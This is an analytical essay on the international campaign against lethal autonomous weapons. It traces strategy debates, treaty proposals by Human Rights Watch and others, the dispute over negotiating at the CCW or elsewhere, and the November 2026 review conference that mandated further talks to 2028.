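Rosert and Sauer divided a campaign's strategy into three parts. The issue-related part is how campaigners describe the problem, the actor-related part is which people and governments they try to win over, and the institution-related part is where they negotiate and under what rules. Rosert and Sauer then compared the campaigns against blinding lasers, antipersonnel mines and autonomous weapons.

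The harm from blinding lasers was easy to explain because everyone can imagine losing their sight and doctors could not restore it. The ICRC worked mainly by persuasion, convening four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 instead of shaming governments in public. The United States first opposed a ban, then became one of its main supporters and secured a narrow text that covered only weapons designed to blind permanently. The CCW's consensus rule did little to obstruct the ban because governments had largely agreed beforehand. Some laser variants had already reached the battlefield by then, so even this precedent was not purely preventive.

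Campaigners against landmines started from a worse position, since most governments regarded the mines as lawful, defensive and useful. They changed this view with hospital data, photographs of survivors and studies that questioned the mines' military value. They published lists of the governments that opposed a ban. When the CCW produced only restrictions, supporters of a ban moved the negotiations elsewhere.

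Rosert and Sauer found little wrong with the new campaign's work on governments and the public. It had experienced lobbyists, support from thousands of AI researchers and favourable opinion polls. They thought its message was weaker. The phrase "killer robots" conveys a threat, but it also recalls science fiction and helps opponents argue that the problem does not exist yet. Autonomy is a function that operators may switch on for some tasks and off for others. An autonomous drone can look exactly like a piloted one, and it leaves no characteristic wound.

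They also saw a risk in relying on the laws of war. If machines became better than soldiers at telling civilians from combatants, the campaign's main legal argument would support autonomous weapons. Campaigners had discussed this problem in London. They answered that the world should not wait to find out whether machines would become that good, which is a reason for caution but does not show that the weapons are unlawful.

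The campaign also lacked powerful allies. In 2020, thirty CCW members supported a ban. Most were from the Global South, and Austria was the only one in the European Union. No government had taken the role that Canada played for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. Even fewer states, 25, had backed the declaration on cluster munitions at the CCW in 2006, shortly before the Oslo Process succeeded, but that group included several European middle powers and was clearly gaining support.

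Rosert and Sauer made three recommendations based on the comparison, though they acknowledged that they could not tell from it which parts of a strategy matter most. One was that the campaign should argue chiefly from human dignity, because a machine should not decide whether a person dies. That objection would hold however much the technology improved. Goose had already told the London meeting that the moral argument would be the most important one, so the advice was mainly about emphasis. The dignity argument is less useful in a case like the Zaporizhzhia drone, whose operators had sent it to attack fuel tanks.

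They also recommended calling for a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a class of weapons. The duty would apply to how people use force, so negotiators would not have to list every forbidden machine.

Finally, Rosert and Sauer wanted supporters to seek a majority vote inside the CCW rather than leave it, arguing that consensus is a tradition, not a requirement of the convention. The Arms Control Association, by contrast, states that every party must agree to a new protocol. Even if Rosert and Sauer are right, CCW members can choose which protocols to join, so the outvoted powers could stay out of this one, as they stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty.

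### The campaign's treaty proposal

By the time Rosert and Sauer's article appeared in May 2020, the campaign had adopted much of what they recommended. In a March 2019 statement, published by Human Rights Watch (2019), the campaign called for a treaty that would prohibit weapons that operate without meaningful human control and establish such control as a principle. That November, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), which Docherty wrote with her Harvard students, set out how such a treaty would work.

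The proposed treaty would apply to every weapon that selects and engages targets on the basis of sensor data. It would impose three kinds of obligation:

- a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, in policing as well as war;
- bans on weapons that by their nature work without such control, for instance because machine learning makes their behaviour too complex to understand, and possibly on all those that target people;
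- rules on how states may use the remaining weapons, such as limits on the area and duration of an attack.

The paper divides control into more specific requirements. Operators should understand the surroundings and the weapon, including what it might identify as a target, and have time to think. The weapon should be predictable and reliable, send its operators relevant information and let them intervene after launch. Limits on when, where and against what it may operate reduce the chance that circumstances will change after the operator's decision. None of these features is enough by itself.

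The argument for a possible ban on weapons that target people is based on dignity. These weapons would identify a person from data such as weight, heat or sound, and the campaign considers it dehumanising to kill people this way, even when an operator has control. Rosert and Sauer welcomed the paper's shift towards a duty to maintain control over weapons.

Wareham maintained in the *Campaigner's Kit* that the goal had never changed, and that human control was a positive way of describing the same ban. The claim is only partly convincing. Goose did call for meaningful human involvement in 2013. But Human Rights Watch had also argued that states should ban the weapons rather than regulate them, because a complete ban is clearer and creates more stigma, whereas the 2019 proposal includes a good deal of regulation.

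In *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a question-and-answer paper from February 2020, Docherty replied that the rules would fill a gap and would not create exceptions to the ban. She also addressed the problem of definition, arguing that the treaty's scope could be broad because its restrictions would be narrower. She thought a treaty would probably not restrict Israel's Iron Dome, for example, which selects incoming rockets by sensor but operates within tight limits, attacks munitions rather than people and lets a human override it.

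Docherty answered the complaint that "meaningful" is too vague by pointing out that courts already apply standards such as "effective control" and clarify them over time. But armies would have to decide what to build before any court had ruled.

Human Rights Watch also found a precedent in the Mine Ban Treaty, which bans mines that a victim sets off but permits those that a soldier detonates by remote control after seeing the target. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* therefore treats human control as one of the treaty's underlying principles. The treaty does not state such a principle, but its distinction between the two kinds of mine gives the campaigners a better link between landmines and killer robots than the charge that both harm civilians indiscriminately.

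The campaign did not adopt the proposal for majority voting. In a November 2019 statement published by Human Rights Watch (2019), the campaign urged states to negotiate "at the CCW or elsewhere". Three months later, Docherty wrote that a strong treaty would probably require leaving the CCW.

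## The dispute over where to negotiate, 2021 to 2026

By the time the CCW held another review conference in December 2021, most of its members wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 states, spoke of an "urgent need" for them, but Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States opposed them. The conference ended by telling the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". On the last day Switzerland and 15 other states complained that governments should use the consensus rule to protect their positions "responsibly and seldom".

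Eleven months later, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *An Agenda for Action*, which urged states to negotiate a treaty elsewhere. Docherty wrote it, and Goose and Wareham edited it. On its release, Docherty said a treaty "needs a more appropriate forum", according to Common Dreams (2022).

### Four lessons from three treaties

The report drew its lessons from the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. The nuclear treaty offered a different route, because governments negotiated it through the UN General Assembly rather than in a process of their own. Norway, Mexico and Austria prepared for the negotiations by holding conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people. In 2016, 123 states voted in the General Assembly to convene a negotiating conference, which met for four weeks in 2017 without the nuclear-armed states.

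The states in each of the three negotiations shared a goal from the start. The Ottawa and Oslo Processes required states to endorse a declaration, and the General Assembly wrote the goal of a nuclear ban into its resolution. But the CCW includes governments that want no new rules. At the GGE's July 2022 meeting, Russia, India and the United States argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties, and Russia added that machines cannot "panic". Cuba replied that panic might be a good quality in a soldier, and Panama objected that the meeting was not there to promote arms.

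The next lesson was to allow votes. Each of the three negotiations let a two-thirds majority decide matters of substance, but only the nuclear conference had to use this rule, because the Netherlands voted against the final text. Under consensus, that one vote would have stopped a treaty that 122 states supported.

In March 2022 Russia used the consensus rule, which lets a single state block a decision, to stop the GGE from adopting an agenda. It did so because Russian delegates could not travel to Geneva, which it blamed on sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine. The group spent two of its five days on this dispute and the other three in closed informal sessions with no official standing. In July Russia reopened the argument by asking for the report to state that nobody had objected to the informal sessions.

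Human Rights Watch also wanted a clear deadline. The three treaties took between seven and fifteen months from launch to adoption, while the CCW had set no date for finishing its work. In July 2022 its members could not agree how long to meet the following year. Most supported a German proposal for 20 days, but Russia and a few others refused.

The last lesson was to involve many kinds of participants, including survivors, aid organisations and small states. Survivors of cluster munitions and landmines lobbied throughout the Oslo Process, and campaigners could do almost everything governments could, but they could not formally propose treaty language or adopt the text. In Geneva in July 2022, Russia and India interrupted an organisation commenting on the GGE's draft report and tried to stop it speaking.

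This is the weakest of the four complaints about the CCW, at least on the evidence of 2022. Many governments, including the United States, defended the organisation, and the chair let it continue. The General Assembly route was worse in one respect, because the nuclear conference shut campaigners and the ICRC out of the meetings that settled the final text. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that this was a serious drawback.

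The report covers three successes but no outside process that failed, so it cannot show how often such processes work. Two of its lessons also conflict, because requiring every participant to endorse a declaration creates a common purpose by excluding governments that disagree. For autonomous weapons, those governments include several of the main developers.

### The objections to leaving

Some CCW members told Human Rights Watch privately that starting a separate process would look like bad faith. In March 2022, the GGE received three new proposals. A group led by the United States suggested principles and best practices, Britain suggested a manual on existing law, and another group wanted a protocol with prohibitions and regulations. Human Rights Watch answered that the first two would not bind anyone and that the need for consensus made the third unrealistic. It also pointed out that the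 CCW's members had agreed in 2019 to call the convention "an appropriate framework", which implies that there can be others.

That reply does not depend on who is building the weapon, and it was fair in 2022, when the talks had no end date. It is harder to make while a group is working towards a deadline that the treaty's supporters have accepted.

The report compared the treaties' memberships as a measure of legitimacy. In 2022 the CCW had 126 parties and its individual protocols had between 96 and 119. The Mine Ban Treaty had 164 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions 110, and the UN secretary-general performs official duties under both. These figures are a good answer to the charge that governments do not take treaties negotiated outside the CCW seriously. They are weaker evidence that the treaties restrain the states that fight most of the large wars, because a membership count gives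 Monaco the same weight as China.

A more difficult objection is that an outside process would lose the major military powers. Human Rights Watch replied that such a process would be open to every state willing to commit to its aim, and that producers and users had joined outside processes before. More than half of the countries with stocks of cluster munitions took part in the Oslo Process, as did two-thirds of the producers and users. Human Rights Watch also argued that if the great powers stayed away, the others could write a stronger text, and stigma would influence the absent states too. It noted that many of the 47 countries that had stocks but had not joined the cluster munitions convention were phasing them out.

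This reply does not apply as well to autonomous weapons. Many of the armies that had cluster munitions gave them up under the treaty, even though the United States, Russia and China did not join. A treaty on autonomous weapons might at first bind mostly countries that have none, which makes the nuclear ban a closer precedent than the landmine or cluster munitions treaties. Retiring an old weapon is also easier than giving up a new one that an army expects to need. And stigma depends on someone noticing a violation, which is difficult when an operator can switch autonomy on for a single flight.

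Such a treaty could still stop its members from buying the weapons or supplying parts for them, and it would give campaigners an agreed standard for criticising states that did not join. Human Rights Watch was probably right that a weak CCW protocol, or none, would do less.

The last objection was that an outside process would neglect security. Human Rights Watch replied that supporters of a treaty were well aware that the weapons could start an arms race, spread to armed groups and make wars easier to begin. It added that a treaty could restrict their development and production as well as their use. These arguments concern global security, and the report does not give a specific answer for a government in the position of the five that left the Mine Ban Treaty because of Russia.

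### The General Assembly and the GGE's draft

After the report came out, governments took the subject to the General Assembly, where a majority can decide, but they did not start an independent process. Resolution 78/241 of December 2023, the Assembly's first on autonomous weapons, passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. Resolution 79/62 passed a year later by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and provided for consultations in New York, which took place in May 2025. Russia voted against both resolutions.

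The second majority was larger than the 157 votes for a landmine ban agreement in December 1996. But many governments could vote for this resolution without accepting the need for a treaty, because it called for more talks, while the 1996 resolution had urged states to pursue a ban. After the New York meeting, Wareham called on states to commit to opening negotiations that year (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The Assembly could have convened a negotiating conference, as it had for nuclear weapons, but did not.

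In Geneva, meanwhile, the GGE had obtained a more specific task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026. Three years of drafting produced a text that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others, much like the campaign's 2019 proposal. Docherty described its main provisions to the group on 1 September 2026, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The draft recognised the need for human judgement and control, and broke it down into several requirements:

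- a responsible chain of command that oversees the weapon;
- limits on the type of target, the area and duration of an attack, its scale and the number of engagements;
- a guarantee that only a person can change the target or the mission;
- a way to deactivate the weapon.

The draft did not ban weapons that target people. The campaign had considered such a ban in 2019 and by now firmly wanted one. Docherty said it could wait for the negotiations, and she asked states to adopt the text as it stood or in a stronger form.

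The GGE adopted a weaker final report. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress the group had made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

By then, Human Rights Watch was directing its public demands at the CCW. In January 2026 its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked members to aim for a negotiating mandate at their November review conference. Docherty repeated the request in September and did not mention another forum. This was a clear change from 2022, when the organisation had said the CCW had run its course, but it does not prove that it had given up on leaving. The CCW now had a draft and a date for deciding its future, so it made sense to see whether members would agree to negotiate before trying anything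 else.

The wider coalition, Stop Killer Robots, also asked for a CCW mandate in its August 2026 briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, but said that starting negotiations mattered more than the choice of forum. It added that if some states did not want to take part, the others should go ahead without them.

The UN and the Red Cross preferred Geneva. In June the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) presented the review conference as a chance to launch negotiations on a new protocol. Two months later the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president said jointly that the conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. The secretary-general had set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty, but ThePrint reported that the GGE's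 chair, In den Bosch, had said in March that states would realistically miss it.

### The November 2026 conference

Before the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it launch negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia objected to the agenda that day, as it had in March 2022.

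Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, describes the week using reports by Politico and NPR. Russia blocked formal negotiations throughout and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Britain's reported resistance is consistent with its position in 2021 and its proposal for a manual in 2022.

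France and Germany took positions in between. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and voluntary parts. Germany, which had belonged to the core group for the landmine ban, supported an "international instrument" but not a binding protocol.

Of the five countries Brian Wood named as developers in 2013, all but China were reported to be resisting binding rules. This supports his warning and weakens Human Rights Watch's argument that producers had joined earlier processes.

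The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The members agreed that a group of experts would "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law and report back in 2028. The decision does not say whether the instrument will be legally binding. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, while around 100 countries wanted them.

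The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, thought the deal showed that diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results". A diplomat from a country that favoured new law told Reuters the deal was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Beatrice Fihn, who had led the campaign for the nuclear ban, said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

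The wording has moved forward since 2021, from "possible measures" to "elements of an instrument" and now to an instrument. The new mandate also has an end date, which addresses part of Human Rights Watch's complaint about deadlines. But Russia or the United States can still block the result in 2028, and the experts could satisfy the mandate with voluntary guidelines.

### What a vote would have changed

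Halfway through the conference, the campaign published a tally headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The CCW has 128 parties, so a two-thirds majority of the whole membership would be 86. If all 98 states were parties and voted for a binding protocol, they would have had 12 votes more than they needed. Under the consensus rule, any one of the other 30 parties could still block the protocol.

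In practice the threshold would probably have been lower, because such votes normally count only states present and voting. If 20 parties had abstained or stayed away, 72 of the remaining 108 votes would have been enough.

The figure of 98, however, is a campaign's count based on what governments said, and it is easier for a government to say it supports a binding instrument than to vote for one against the United States. Reuters' figure of around 100 is close but may rest on the same count. In August the campaign had put support at 130 countries, which must include some outside the CCW because the convention has fewer members than that.

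According to Stanciuc, even some of the firmest supporters, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The majority had to make the concessions in Geneva, whereas the voting rule in Oslo in 1997 had put the pressure on the United States. A two-thirds rule could therefore have changed the text even if nobody had called a vote. The outvoted powers could still have refused to join the protocol, as they could under Rosert and Sauer's proposal for voting inside the CCW.

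The convention may offer another way around a veto. Stop Killer Robots pointed to Article 8, under which any party can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN secretary-general. If a majority of the 128 parties (at least 65) agrees, he must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text.

That margin is too small to rely on, because a government willing to negotiate from a text may not want a conference that the United States and Russia oppose. If the Arms Control Association is right about the rules, a majority could convene the conference but would still need every party's agreement to adopt the protocol.

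### Whether another government would lead

A process outside the CCW would need a government to announce it and host the meetings. Norway offered to do this on the last day of the failed CCW conference in 2006. Neither the Reuters nor the Associated Press report on the November 2026 conference mentions a similar offer. Reuters reported only that some observers and former military officials thought states should be prepared to consider a process outside the current framework.

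Canada and Norway were not among the seven countries that proposed negotiations, but all of the seven except Panama had helped to lead work on the earlier treaties. Austria, Ireland and Mexico had belonged to the core groups for all three. Belgium had helped to lead the work on landmines, New Zealand on cluster munitions and Brazil on nuclear weapons.

Any of these governments could invite willing states to a capital, as Axworthy did in 1996. The UN secretary-general and the ICRC supported him immediately, but in 2026 both put their hopes in the CCW. A government that issued such an invitation before 2028 would also have to explain why it was leaving talks whose mandate it had just accepted.
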